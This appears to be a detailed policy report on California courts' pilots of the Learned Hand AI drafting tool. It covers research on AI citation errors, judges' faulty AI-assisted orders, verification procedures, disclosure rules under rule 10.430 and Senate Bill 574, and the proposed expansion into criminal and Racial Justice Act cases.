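Newer versions haven't eliminated the problem. LLRX describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer had prepared it with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an October case about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that errors still reach courts, but not how common they are.

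The most detailed recent test, from Princeton University, is *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The researchers gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 citations in the resulting documents. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name didn't match the reference.

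By that measure, early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. The count left out real cases that the models misdescribed, so the full error rates were presumably higher.

Learned Hand probably invents cases less often than these chatbots did, because it draws on a set collection and checks its citations. But a newer chatbot model was not always more accurate than an older one, so Learned Hand could get worse at some tasks if its suppliers update their models during the year. An attorney who learned to trust it in March might then trust it too much in September.

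The Princeton researchers also tested AI as a citation checker, which is closer to what Learned Hand's verification passes are supposed to do. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of case holdings, most of them wrong, and ran the checkers on 390 of these items.

The version of GPT-5 that could search the web and a free database of court opinions found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of its flags pointed to actual errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found 63 percent of the errors, and about 76 percent of its flags were right.

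GPT-5 caught 95.2 percent of the misquotations and 83.2 percent of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page references. Page numbers for many opinions are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which the checkers couldn't use. All but the weakest model caught more than 80 percent of the invented cases.

A commercial product with better access to case law might check page references well. It might also raise fewer false alarms, because GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the correct citations that were missing from the free database. But the excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each, and full rulings would give a checker more chances to make mistakes. The errors were also far more common than they should be in a court's drafts. If errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and attorneys may start to dismiss the flags.

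*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested models on material from Korean judicial tasks, which are closer to judging. In one case, the Korean Supreme Court voided a mortgage contract because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it, and rejected the lower court's reasoning. One model approved a summary that said the Supreme Court had agreed with that reasoning. Another approved a summary that had the right outcome but left out the court's rebuttal. Both models were fairly small, so Learned Hand's may do better, but the examples show how a verification pass could approve a bad summary.

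In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), judges graded rulings that AI models had written for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates and parties with more than 97 percent accuracy, but across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72 percent and the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40 percent. The judges noted that the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." The models are old and the law was Polish, so the percentages are a poor guide to the California pilots. The gap between extracting facts and reasoning about them is more relevant, and it is a reason to check a draft ruling's analysis more closely than its list of parties.

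### Two federal judges' orders

AI errors have already appeared in court orders. In 2025, two federal judges admitted to Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used generative AI to prepare faulty orders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, invented quotations attributed to defendants and references to people who weren't in the case.

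In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities lawsuit. Neals wrote that his chambers released the draft decision by mistake on June 30, 2025, and withdrew it as soon as they learned of the problem, according to Fox News. He had already banned generative AI in legal research and drafting, but only verbally. FedScoop reported that he has since put the ban in writing. A written ban is harder to overlook, but someone still has to check the citations to catch a violation.

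In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity while drafting a temporary order against a state law restricting diversity programs. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but his chambers had docketed an early draft that hadn't gone through them. The order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties. It also cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record, and attributed phrases to the law that aren't in it.

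Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the injunction he had later issued in the case and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeals court also found he had misread Supreme Court precedents. The court imposed no sanctions. The parties lost more than a year of work on the injunction and had to start again.

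Wingate's chambers now have a second law clerk independently review every draft before he sees it, and they attach printed copies of all the cited cases to the final draft. Printing the cases should reveal any that were invented, but the second clerk also has to check the facts against the record to catch an invented witness.

Learned Hand might have prevented some of these errors, because links to the case file would make it easier to notice that a declaration didn't exist. But the links wouldn't have kept Wingate's chambers from releasing the wrong draft. Courts that post tentative rulings by a 3 p.m. deadline face the same risk, since a half-checked draft and a finished one may sit in the same folder.

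### How small error rates add up

Suppose a draft ruling has 24 citations, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a figure invented for this example. The chance that all 24 are right is 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79 percent. That leaves about a 21 percent chance of at least one error.

If a reviewer catches nine in ten errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.1 percent per citation. About 24 in 1,000 such rulings would still contain an error, compared with about 214 without review.

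The same calculation with the Princeton rates shows how much the result depends on the tool.

| Chance that a citation is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 24 citations, without review | If review catches nine in ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 21% | 2.4% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o model) | 26% | 2.9% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 80% | 15% |

The calculation treats errors as independent. They may cluster, because a tool that gets one issue wrong could cite several cases wrongly in the same section. Fewer rulings would then contain errors, but the faulty ones would contain more.

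A second reviewer helps most by checking the sources independently. The 2.4 percent would fall to about 1.2 percent if the judge caught half of the errors the research attorney missed, but it would not change if the judge trusted the attorney's check. These figures don't include missed arguments or evidence, which a review of the citations wouldn't find.

### A checking procedure

Neither Los Angeles nor Riverside has published its checking procedure. Los Angeles judges must review and edit AI drafts before adopting them, but a judge could comply by improving only the prose. A procedure that covers every error in the table would have to begin before anyone reads the tool's output.

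For the research attorney:

1. Read the motion, opposition and reply first. List each side's arguments and the evidence it relies on.
2. Compare the list with the tool's summary or draft. Add anything missing, and look at the original evidence wherever the parties disagree about the facts.
3. Open every cited case in a research service other than Learned Hand. Confirm that it exists, that it is still good law and that it supports the specific claim.
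4. Compare every quotation with the original, including quotations from testimony.
5. Find the legal test for the motion in a statute or leading case, and confirm that the draft applies it throughout.
6. Search for contrary authority that the tool and the parties may have missed.
7. Give the judge a short note that identifies the AI-assisted parts, the checks completed and the errors corrected. Keep the tool's original draft.

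For the judge:

1. Read the briefs and write down a provisional view before opening the draft, to limit anchoring.
2. Read the cases and evidence on which the outcome depends, even if the attorney has checked them.
3. Pick a few less important citations at random and check those too. If one is wrong, send the whole draft back.
4. Ask whether the losing side would recognize its best argument in the ruling.
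5. Before release, confirm that the file is the approved version. After the hearing, check any new AI-assisted text in the same way.

This procedure is stricter than California's rules clearly require. A court could reasonably shorten it for a routine motion with three citations and no disputed facts. It should be more reluctant to do so for summary judgment, where missing one piece of testimony can wrongly end a case.

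Los Angeles judges can use the tool without a research attorney, and those who do have to do both sets of checks themselves. In Riverside, the attorneys who generate the memos can do the first set, but without their note the judge won't know that the second is necessary.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Suppose a research attorney normally spends 12 hours on a summary judgment motion: five reading the papers, four on research and three writing. Learned Hand produces a memo with 24 citations in a few minutes. The attorney still spends five hours on the papers, then four hours checking the citations at ten minutes each and one hour correcting the memo. The total is 10 hours, so the tool has saved two.

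An attorney who skipped the papers and only checked and corrected the memo would finish in five hours. Most of the apparent saving would come from skipping the reading, the step that catches missing arguments and evidence. These hours are invented, but with any realistic figures, a court with a heavy backlog would be tempted to skip the reading.

Williams describes a "verification-value paradox," in which the need to check AI output by hand often leaves little net benefit. The paradox may be weaker for courts than for law firms. Many of the cases cited in a ruling come from the parties' briefs, and a careful research attorney would check those anyway. The extra work is mainly checking the authorities that the tool adds. If the links cut the average check from ten minutes to five, the example would take eight hours, a third less.

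A saving of that size would help Los Angeles, where Riff blames the delay in hearing motions on research attorneys' limited capacity. But it would be far smaller than one would expect from how fast the tool drafts, and the judge might not save any time.

Checking the parties' own citations may be a better use of the tool. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In May, CalMatters reported that the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented nearly 90 cases of AI-related mistakes in California-based courts since August 2024. Liu and colleagues suggest using AI checkers to help law clerks screen filings. A false alarm would take an attorney a few minutes to resolve, and the attorney would still check by hand any citation the judge planned to rely on. A missed error would therefore leave the court no worse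 off than it is now, as long as nobody treated an unflagged brief as verified.

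## When AI use must be disclosed

Rule 10.430 requires a court to disclose that AI wrote a work only when the work is provided to the public and consists entirely of AI output. If a research attorney corrects even one citation in a ruling drafted by Learned Hand, the court probably no longer has to disclose. Judges deciding cases have no duty to disclose AI use, only a recommendation to consider it. If the pilots run as the two courts describe them, neither is likely to produce a document that needs a notice.

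### Which works need a notice

The rule that the Judicial Council of California adopted requires a court's policy to mandate a notice when the court provides the public with text, images or audio whose final version consists "entirely of generative AI outputs." The notice can be a label, a watermark or a statement. It must be clear and understandable, name the AI system and describe how the court used it. A footer that reads only "AI-assisted" would not be enough, because it omits the system's name and how the court used it.

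In its June 2025 report to the Judicial Council of California, the task force explained that the disclosure clause was meant for things like chatbots, because people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and for other content that no person had created or edited. A court therefore has to label a chatbot's answer about courthouse parking, but not a summary judgment ruling in which a person wrote one of the 20 paragraphs, even if Learned Hand found the key testimony, recommended the winner and wrote the other 19.

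The report doesn't explain how much editing is enough to avoid disclosure. Read literally, the rule no longer applies once somebody corrects a misspelled name. A court could sensibly decide that trivial corrections don't count, since they don't show that anyone thought about the ruling. Stating this in its local use policy would be safer than relying on the word "entirely."

The meaning of "final version" could also be disputed for tentative rulings. The better reading is that the text a court posts is the final version of that document, because parties act on it and in some courts it becomes the ruling if nobody contests it. Someone could still argue that only the later order needs a notice, because a tentative ruling is by definition not final.

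The phrase "provided to the public" clearly covers a tentative ruling on a court's website and excludes an internal memo. A ruling in a confidential case is harder to classify because only the parties may see it. If a court read the phrase strictly, the people most affected by the ruling might never be notified that AI was used.

### From "substantial portion" to "entirely"

The draft rule that the Judicial Council of California circulated in March 2025 would have covered many more documents than the final rule does. It required disclosure if AI output made up "a substantial portion of the content" in the final version of a written or visual work. The draft rule didn't specify what a notice had to contain, though the model policy called for a visible label that named the system. The final rule requires the notice to name the system and describe how the court used AI, and it also covers audio.

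Twelve of the 19 public comments dealt with disclosure, and the commenters disagreed about which way to change the draft. Several wanted staff to disclose any use of AI, even if they had used it only for early drafts. Several also wanted Standard 10.80 to require judges to disclose any use of AI in a document or statement shared with the public.

Others wanted to make disclosure optional for staff, or thought it might be unnecessary in some or all cases. One superior court argued that if other safeguards were mandatory, requiring disclosure might sometimes "impose an undue administrative burden without meaningfully enhancing public trust or ..." It also thought the requirement would discourage appropriate uses of AI.

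Many commenters objected that "substantial portion" was vague. One asked whether it meant a percentage of the text or an important part of it, however short. Suppose Learned Hand wrote only 60 words (3 percent) of a 2,000-word ruling in the supermarket case, but those words contain the entire explanation of why a jury must decide whether employees should have noticed the spill.

The task force considered defining the phrase but thought it was too early, because courts were only beginning to find uses for AI. It was also unsure that disclosure would help when AI only assisted people, such as by doing legal research or editing human-written text. Readers might learn little about the quality of the work from a notice, and might assume that the work was unreliable or that no human was involved, even with an explanation to the contrary. The task force expected the duties to verify AI material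 and address bias, along with existing ethics rules, to deal with the most serious risks.

These reasons are convincing for a research database or a grammar checker, but less so for Learned Hand's draft rulings. The final rule treats a ruling that AI drafted and a judge edited the same as one that a judge wrote and AI edited, where the reasoning is still the judge's. In an AI-drafted ruling, the reasoning may have come from the software, and a reader can't tell how much of it the judge worked through independently.

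The task force planned to keep gathering information about how courts use AI and then decide whether a different disclosure requirement was needed. It also noted in its report that any court can adopt a broader requirement in its own policy.

Some courts may have accidentally adopted a stricter disclosure duty than the rule requires. The February 2025 model policy includes the "substantial portion" test in one of its required sections. The task force promised to update the template, but a court that copied the February version and never revised it would still have the stricter duty.

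Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the final "entirely" test. It requires a notice but uses "should" for the notice's contents, where the rule uses "must." The difference is small, and the rule allows policies to use substantially similar language, but a court writing its own policy would still do better to use "must."

### What judges are asked to consider

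Standard 10.80 recommends that a judge "consider whether to disclose" AI use if AI helps create content provided to the public. The standard covers more documents than the rule, which applies only when AI wrote all of the content. It also covers an AI draft that the judge edited heavily, and arguably a ruling that the judge wrote alone from an AI-generated memo.

But a judge can follow the recommendation completely by briefly considering disclosure and deciding against it. The standard doesn't list factors to weigh or describe what a notice should contain. It also doesn't suggest keeping a record of the decision, so nobody outside the judge's chambers could tell whether the judge had considered disclosure.

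Judges also can't consider disclosing AI use they don't know about, and research attorneys don't have to tell them that a memo came from Learned Hand. A local use policy could fix this by requiring staff to label AI-assisted memos, even if the court never disclosed the AI use to the parties.

Several commenters asked for a mandatory standard, but the task force kept its disclosure recommendation unchanged and left the question to the ethics code. Without ethics guidance on AI, judges have little help deciding when they should disclose their use of it.

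### The supermarket ruling under each rule

Suppose the supermarket's motion is pending and the court has adopted only the rule's minimum requirements. The table compares four documents that Learned Hand could help produce. It also includes the March 2025 draft to show the effect of the change in wording.

| Document | March 2025 draft of the rule | Final rule 10.430 | Standard 10.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
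| Research attorney's internal memo | No notice | No notice | Judge should consider disclosure if the memo is used to create the ruling |
| Tentative ruling drafted by AI, then edited by the attorney and judge | Notice probably required, if it counts as staff work and much of the AI text remains | No notice | Judge should consider disclosure |
| Unedited tentative ruling that the attorney generated and the judge adopted | Notice required if it counts as staff work | Notice required if it counts as staff work | Judge should consider disclosure |
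| Unedited ruling that the judge generated and issued alone | No notice | No notice | Judge should consider disclosure |

The change from "substantial portion" to "entirely" matters most for tentative rulings that AI drafts and people then edit. If Los Angeles starts using Learned Hand's drafts in pending cases, these are the documents the tool is most likely to help produce.

The rules for staff and judges conflict over an unedited ruling from a research attorney. The task force acknowledged this possibility but didn't explain which rule would apply. A court could avoid the conflict by requiring a notice whenever staff generated the text, regardless of who signed it.

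The judge who works alone has no duty to disclose under either version, even though that judge's ruling involves the least human work of the four. The task force thinks the ethics code probably forbids judges to have AI write their opinions at all. But if a judge did it anyway, the parties would get no notice that might lead them to complain.

### What the Los Angeles and Riverside policies add

According to CalMatters, both courts' policies also use the "entirely" test. Its summary lists a "decision" among the documents covered. That could include judges' rulings, or it could mean only decisions that staff draft or judges' administrative decisions.

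Whether the disclosure rules apply to a judge's own rulings depends on the clause that defines who and what each policy covers. For example, Santa Barbara's policy covers judicial officers only for tasks "outside their adjudicative role," so its disclosure section doesn't apply to a judge's own ruling, even though that section refers broadly to any written work. If the Los Angeles and Riverside policies have the same limit, the word "decision" adds little. The news summary doesn't indicate whether they do.

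Even the broader reading would make little difference to the pilots. Los Angeles requires judges to review and edit AI drafts before adopting them, and a draft that a judge has edited isn't entirely AI output. A notice would be necessary only if a judge adopted a draft unchanged, which the editing requirement seems to rule out. If Los Angeles is testing only on motions that have already been decided, its practice drafts never reach the public. Riverside's attorneys use the tool mainly for research memos, which stay inside the court.

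Both courts can therefore comply with the disclosure rule without telling litigants anything, so compliance is a poor measure of how open the pilots are.

### Lawyers will have to tell judges

Senate Bill 574 won't require judges to disclose anything either. The enacted text on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site will require attorneys to disclose AI use for every document they submit to the court.

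California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) describes this as a duty to disclose when attorneys use AI to produce those documents. The statute's wording may be broader, because it doesn't clearly exclude a brief that a lawyer wrote alone after using AI for research. It also doesn't specify what the disclosure should look like. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* points out that the statute doesn't define "the court," so it is uncertain whether the duty applies to California lawyers in federal court.

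In the supermarket case, lawyers for both sides would have to tell the judge if they used AI on their briefs. The judge could then use Learned Hand to compare those briefs and draft a ruling without telling the lawyers. A shopper without a lawyer wouldn't have to disclose AI use under the bill either.

The bill might require somewhat more of the court's research attorneys, if preparing work for a judge counts as practicing law. Attorneys covered by the bill must also "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content provided to the public, nearly the same wording as in Standard 10.80. A research attorney who used Learned Hand to draft a tentative ruling would then be legally required to consider disclosure, though not to disclose, while the judge who issued the ruling would still only be advised to consider it.

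Under the June version of the bill, judges would have had to disclose AI use in all four supermarket examples, including the memo once the judge issued a ruling based on it.

ComplexDiscovery reports that one set of amendments, printed on July 2, removed the judges' duty and added a duty for lawyers to disclose AI use to the court. At the July 1 hearing, Senator Umberg told the committee that the bill "just adds transparency to the use of artificial intelligence." He had described the aim more broadly on June 30, when the judges' duty was still in the bill, saying he wanted "to become transparent as to how AI is implemented in the courts," according to the Daily Journal. The final bill requires disclosure of lawyers' use of AI in court, but not judges'.

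Supporters of disclosure will have another chance to argue for it during the required public review of Standard 10.80. The Judicial Council could change "should consider whether to disclose" to "should disclose" for draft rulings and recommended outcomes. The standard would still be a recommendation, but a judge who didn't disclose using AI for those purposes would no longer be following it.

### What a litigant can find out

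Both courts refused to answer when CalMatters asked whether plaintiffs know that Learned Hand is being tested on their cases. Los Angeles tests it only on motions that judges have already decided. That is a reasonable argument against requiring notice if the whole case is over, but a decided motion can belong to a case that is still heading for trial.

The judge might deny the supermarket's motion in the spring, then test Learned Hand on the same papers in July. In the practice draft, the supermarket wins. Neither side has seen the draft's analysis of the evidence, but the judge may now preside over the trial after reading it. The parties would probably want to know, even though it might not affect anything. The court could avoid this by testing only on closed cases or giving the drafts to a different judge.

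The lack of disclosure may matter more in Riverside, which hasn't publicly limited its pilot to motions that have already been decided. A party there could lose a motion partly because of an AI-assisted memo and be unable to tell from the ruling.

A party's simplest option is to ask the judge whether anyone who researched or drafted the ruling used generative AI and, if so, which system they used and for which parts. A judge asked only "Did you use AI?" could honestly say no after relying on a memo that a research attorney had generated with AI.

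None of the disclosure provisions requires a judge to answer when asked whether AI was used, and the judge may not know. Lawyers who appear before the same judge every month may hesitate to ask, because the question could sound like an accusation that the judge didn't do the work. In courts that post tentative rulings by 3 p.m. and require notice of argument by 4 p.m., a party has as little as an hour to read the ruling and decide whether to contest it, and without a hearing there may be no convenient chance to ask.

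A public records request is better for learning about the pilot as a whole. CalMatters used such requests to get the courts' AI policies and also obtained emails between Learned Hand's founder and Riverside officials. A litigant or reporter could ask for the signed contract, the written instructions to pilot users and a list of the kinds of motions tested.

These documents could show that a court allows the tool for discovery motions, but probably not whether anyone used it on a particular motion. A request for the prompts, memos and drafts in a single case would be much more likely to fail, because courts normally treat a judge's internal deliberations as confidential. The court's response could also arrive long after the ruling. By late May, 51 of the state's 58 superior courts had responded to CalMatters.

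Suing a judge over suspected AI use is unlikely to help. ComplexDiscovery describes *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had let AI decide his case without human deliberation. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit because judges are immune from suits over normal judicial acts, such as issuing a ruling. The court did not decide whether the state judge had used AI. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote that if the claim were true, the remedy would be an appeal or judicial discipline.

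An appeal could correct a ruling that cites an invented case, but it would be much less useful for discovering that AI had written a ruling with no obvious mistakes, because the appellate court would mainly review the ruling itself. A disciplinary complaint would need some evidence of AI use, which litigants lack, so in practice they depend on the court to tell them when it has used AI.

### Whether courts should tell litigants more

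Kralik wants judges to disclose any use of a program that "mimics judicial decision making." He argues that parties shouldn't have to wonder whether a judge or a computer program drafted their ruling. He also wants people to be able to review and criticize how such a program was developed and what information goes into it. With a notice, a party would know that the judge used Learned Hand but still couldn't run the tool or examine how it reached its answer.

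Judge Schwartz agrees that courts should be more open but would give judges more discretion. Schwartz argues that secrecy makes legitimate concerns worse, because people who don't know how a court uses AI may imagine something more troubling than the reality. Schwartz wants courts to publish what their legal AI products can do and what technological and ethical limits apply to them. Schwartz also says judges should consider disclosure in individual cases, particularly if they use AI in ways that litigants wouldn't reasonably expect.

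Both pilots could publish the tool's capabilities and limits now, with little effort and without identifying any case. The test for individual cases is harder to apply because it depends on what people expect, which depends partly on what courts tell them. As AI becomes routine in law, judges could conclude that litigants expect it and that disclosure is no longer necessary, even for draft rulings.

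Disclosure also has a practical benefit that the task force's report doesn't discuss. A party who knows that AI drafted a tentative ruling knows which mistakes to look for. The shopper's lawyer could check whether the draft mentioned the employee's testimony and whether the cited cases support the ruling, then ask for a hearing if something was missing. The lawyers already know the file, so they may be the quickest to spot an omission.

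How much of a burden disclosure would be depends on how much courts would have to disclose. Adding two sentences to a ruling takes a minute, but tracking every use of AI would take much longer, because Santa Barbara's policy counts Westlaw's CoCounsel, Grammarly and the AI summaries in Google search as generative AI. If courts had to disclose any use, almost every ruling might eventually carry the same notice, and readers would learn to ignore it. The June version of Senate Bill 574 had this weakness, since a judge who relied on an AI search summary might have had to make the same disclosure as one who adopted a complete AI draft.

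The task force's concern about unjustified mistrust is plausible, but its report relies on commenters' predictions and cites no experiment or survey on how people react to notices about AI use. It is also too early to call mistrust of Learned Hand unjustified, because the company hasn't published its accuracy results. Litigants might trust a court even less if they learned about its AI use from a newspaper instead of from the court. A notice that explains what people checked would probably cause less alarm than a bare label, although the task force doubted that explanations would always help.

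The best argument against disclosure may be that courts generally don't disclose what human assistants do. If a research attorney can write most of a ruling without notice, it may seem odd to require notice when software writes less of it.

Lawyers already know roughly what research attorneys do, but they have no comparable knowledge of Learned Hand and can't find out how often it leaves out evidence. The court is also still evaluating whether the tool is good enough to use. This is a strong reason to disclose its use during a pilot in live cases, even if disclosure becomes less important once the tool has a public record of reliable work.

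A reasonable compromise would be to require a notice whenever AI recommends who should win or writes substantive text that remains in a ruling. Ordinary research and grammar corrections wouldn't require one. The rule would cover the edited tentative ruling in the supermarket case and a ruling based on an AI memo that recommended an outcome. Courts would still have to decide what counts as substantive, but a paragraph explaining why a party wins clearly would. Research attorneys would also have to label AI use in their memos so the judge knows when to disclose it.

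### Writing the notice

If a research attorney generated the supermarket ruling and the judge adopted it without changes, this notice would meet the rule's requirements:

> Learned Hand, a generative AI system, wrote the entire text of this tentative ruling from the parties' motion papers. The judge reviewed it and adopted it without changes.

The first sentence names the system and describes how the court used it. Naming Learned Hand should be enough, because the rule requires courts to identify the system, not the language models behind it. The second sentence is optional, but without it readers might assume that no human was involved. A court should include that sentence only if the judge has reviewed the text.

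The rule doesn't require a notice for an edited ruling, but a court that wanted to give one could write:

> A court research attorney used Learned Hand, a generative AI system, to prepare the first draft of this tentative ruling. The attorney checked its citations and evidence against the originals, and the judge read the parties' papers and revised the draft.

Either notice should go at the top of the tentative ruling, so the parties see it before the deadline to request a hearing. If the tentative ruling becomes the order, the notice should stay and be updated to reflect any changes the judge made after argument.

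## Evaluating the tool before extending it to other cases

The Los Angeles contract lets the court extend Learned Hand from civil motions to criminal, family and probate cases, but neither pilot court has published a standard the tool must meet first. Rule 10.430 doesn't require one. The state's contracting manual requires courts to check AI products for errors and bias but doesn't set a minimum standard.

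### What the courts say about evaluation

Slayton told CalMatters that the Los Angeles court will evaluate the tool every quarter and keep it in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable." He didn't describe the evaluation. A spokesperson later wrote that the court holds Learned Hand to the same expectations as law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing.

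Those expectations are sensible, but to test the tool, the court would also need to specify how many memos it will grade, who will grade them and what result would stop the expansion. Officials declined to describe their criteria in detail. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, said she had learned only recently that the tool might be used beyond civil cases.

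Riverside has no criteria or thresholds for expansion. Galkin said the court doesn't know whether expansion is likely and is asking only whether the tool helps staff for now. That is reasonable for a $10,000 trial, but staff can find a tool helpful without noticing what it leaves out.

Learned Hand points to two earlier evaluations. In the March announcement on Business Wire, Klapper said the Los Angeles court had put it through "a rigorous evaluation." The company also said that users in a Michigan Supreme Court pilot compared its output with the court's own work from past cases, which is a good basis for a test. But the company had still not published its accuracy or bias results in May.

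Riff (2026) answered Kralik in a September letter, *Los Angeles Superior Court*, promising that human judges will always make the decisions. Litigants also need to know how good the drafts are, which the promise does not address.

### What the contracting manual adds

When the AI task force wrote rule 10.430, it left out commenters' proposals on benchmarking, record-keeping and procurement. It also rejected a suggestion from Court of Appeal Justice Lamar Baker. He opposed letting judges use AI to decide cases, but said that if the Judicial Council of California insisted, it should start with something like a small pilot program and tell the public much more about it. In its June 2025 report to the council, the task force replied that statewide limits could hold back innovation. The two pilots are small, as Baker wanted, but not very transparent.

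The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Administration* (2025) proposed adding a section on generative AI to the Judicial Branch Contracting Manual, whose procurement rules courts must follow. The Los Angeles court supported the proposal, and the section is now in the manual. Both pilots began after the section's proposed start date of January 1, 2026.

Under the Judicial Council of California's manual, a court "should" assess the risks before it approves a contract that includes generative AI. A senior official should then confirm in writing that the purchase may proceed. During the contract, the court "must monitor, assess, and validate" what the contractor delivers, checking for inaccuracies, hallucinations, bias and inequitable outcomes.

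Both courts have a binding duty to evaluate Learned Hand. The manual doesn't prescribe a method or a sample size, so a court could arguably comply by having someone read ten memos. It also doesn't require courts to publish their findings.

The manual may still help outsiders, because it tells courts to keep the written confirmation in the contract file and warns that the public can see most procurement records. A reporter could ask both courts for the confirmation and any risk assessment behind it. The Los Angeles records might show whether anyone considered criminal cases before the court signed.

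The Judicial Council of California's *GenAI Contract Provisions* offers optional sample terms for higher-risk projects. Under these terms, the contractor would have to measure the accuracy and bias of its output over time, share the measurements and the underlying output, and let the court audit them. If the Los Angeles contract includes these terms, the court can demand test data that the company hasn't published.

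The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a contracting checklist from a policy research group, recommends specifying fairness metrics and retesting after every update. It also advises buyers to keep the right to refuse an update that changes the risks. That right would be useful with Learned Hand, whose three model suppliers regularly release new versions.

A statewide assessment is unlikely to be ready in time for the pilots. The Judicial Council of California's *Information Technology Advisory Committee Annual Agenda* (2026), revised in June, includes a project to identify uses of AI in courts and assess risks such as unreliability and bias. The project still needed resources and direction from the task force before it could start, and would then take about a year.

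### The criminal, family and probate proposals

The Los Angeles contract names two kinds of criminal motion. The Riverside court has only discussed criminal matters by email, suggesting that Klapper focus on those "with the largest paper records."

| Possible use | What the judge decides | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to suppress evidence | Whether prosecutors may use evidence that the defense says police obtained illegally | Los Angeles contract |
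| Motion for post-conviction relief | Whether to reopen a conviction or sentence | Los Angeles contract |
| Racial Justice Act petition | Whether racial bias affected a conviction or sentence | Allowed by the Los Angeles contract; an example in Klapper's email to Riverside |
| Family cases | Matters such as custody and support | Los Angeles roadmap |
| Probate cases | Matters such as wills and conservatorships | Los Angeles roadmap; already part of Riverside's pilot |
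| Death penalty habeas petition | Whether a death sentence, or the conviction behind it, is unlawful | Riverside emails |
| Parole revocation | Whether someone broke the terms of parole and should return to custody | Riverside emails |

Riverside's suggestion makes sense as a way to save time, because the tool's speed helps most with a huge record. However, the output is also hardest to check when the record is huge. An attorney can read every page of a slip-and-fall motion before opening the tool's summary, but in a death penalty case the attorney may have to rely on the summary to decide which pages to read.

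Motions to suppress raise another difficulty because they often depend on whether the judge believes a police officer's testimony at the hearing. A tool that drafts a ruling from the written papers before the hearing can't take that testimony into account, and the judge may then listen to the officer with the draft ruling already in mind.

### The Racial Justice Act dispute

California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020, lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. A prisoner files a petition, and if a judge finds merit in it, the court appoints a lawyer, receives briefs and schedules evidentiary hearings before ruling. CalMatters reports that courts are handling a wave of these claims.

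In March 2026, Judges Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, who lead the Los Angeles court's criminal branch, told colleagues at a luncheon that Learned Hand could assist with these petitions in the future. According to one judge who attended, they said the tool could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it advance. A second judge remembered the presentation. Both spoke anonymously because of judicial conduct rules.

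Slayton and Klapper denied that the court has any plans to use the tool this way. A spokesperson then confirmed that the contract permits it, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way." Both accounts can be true if the contract allows this use but nobody has scheduled it. The idea also came up outside the luncheon. When Klapper asked Riverside which motions "generate the most pain," his own examples included the Racial Justice Act.

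The tool's errors could be harder to catch when a judge first screens a petition, because the petitioner may have no lawyer at that stage. In a civil motion, the losing side's lawyer could point out an omission in the tool's draft at the hearing. But if the tool drafts a denial that overlooks a prosecutor's remark on page 900 of the trial transcript, a prisoner without a lawyer might never get a hearing at which to raise it.

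### Objections and replies

District Attorney Hochman said the contract's two criminal motions were his "greatest concern." An error could wrongly send someone to prison or let a guilty person go free. He is also reluctant to trust the tool's analysis because he doesn't know everything that goes into it. He considers AI inevitable but better suited to routine, repetitive tasks.

Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specializes in Racial Justice Act cases, said it would be "highly problematic and bordering on unethical" for a judge to review the petitions with the tool. These cases often depend on words with racial undertones, which she considers far beyond what AI can understand.

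The first anonymous judge feared that courts would get stuck on the tool's initial analysis and said that using it would treat people as interchangeable. The second would not trust the tool or use it to summarize a petition.

Slayton replied that the court is being deliberate and won't extend the tool until an evaluation shows it is effective. Klapper said a Racial Justice Act version would need a bias evaluation and joint development with the court. He said he is more hesitant about criminal work because people's liberty is at stake. He argues that a machine has an advantage over a human judge because people can test it for bias, though he doesn't claim that his product is free of bias.

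Klapper is right about the software's advantage. Testers can run the same petition through it thousands of times, changing only the petitioner's race, while a judge asked to decide the petition twice would remember the first version. But this advantage is only theoretical until someone runs the test and publishes the results.

A test could also settle part of Lashley-Haynes's objection. The court could collect decided cases in which a judge found coded racial language, remove the rulings and see how often the tool notices the language. A good score would undermine the claim that AI can't recognize such language. It wouldn't address the first judge's objection to having a machine assess a person's experience of racism, however accurately.

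### The rule's two bias duties

Rule 10.430 requires local use policies to prohibit using generative AI to "unlawfully discriminate against or disparately impact" people based on race, sex, disability, socioeconomic status and other listed characteristics. The policies must also require users to take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content from any AI material they use. Standard 10.80 recommends the same to judges.

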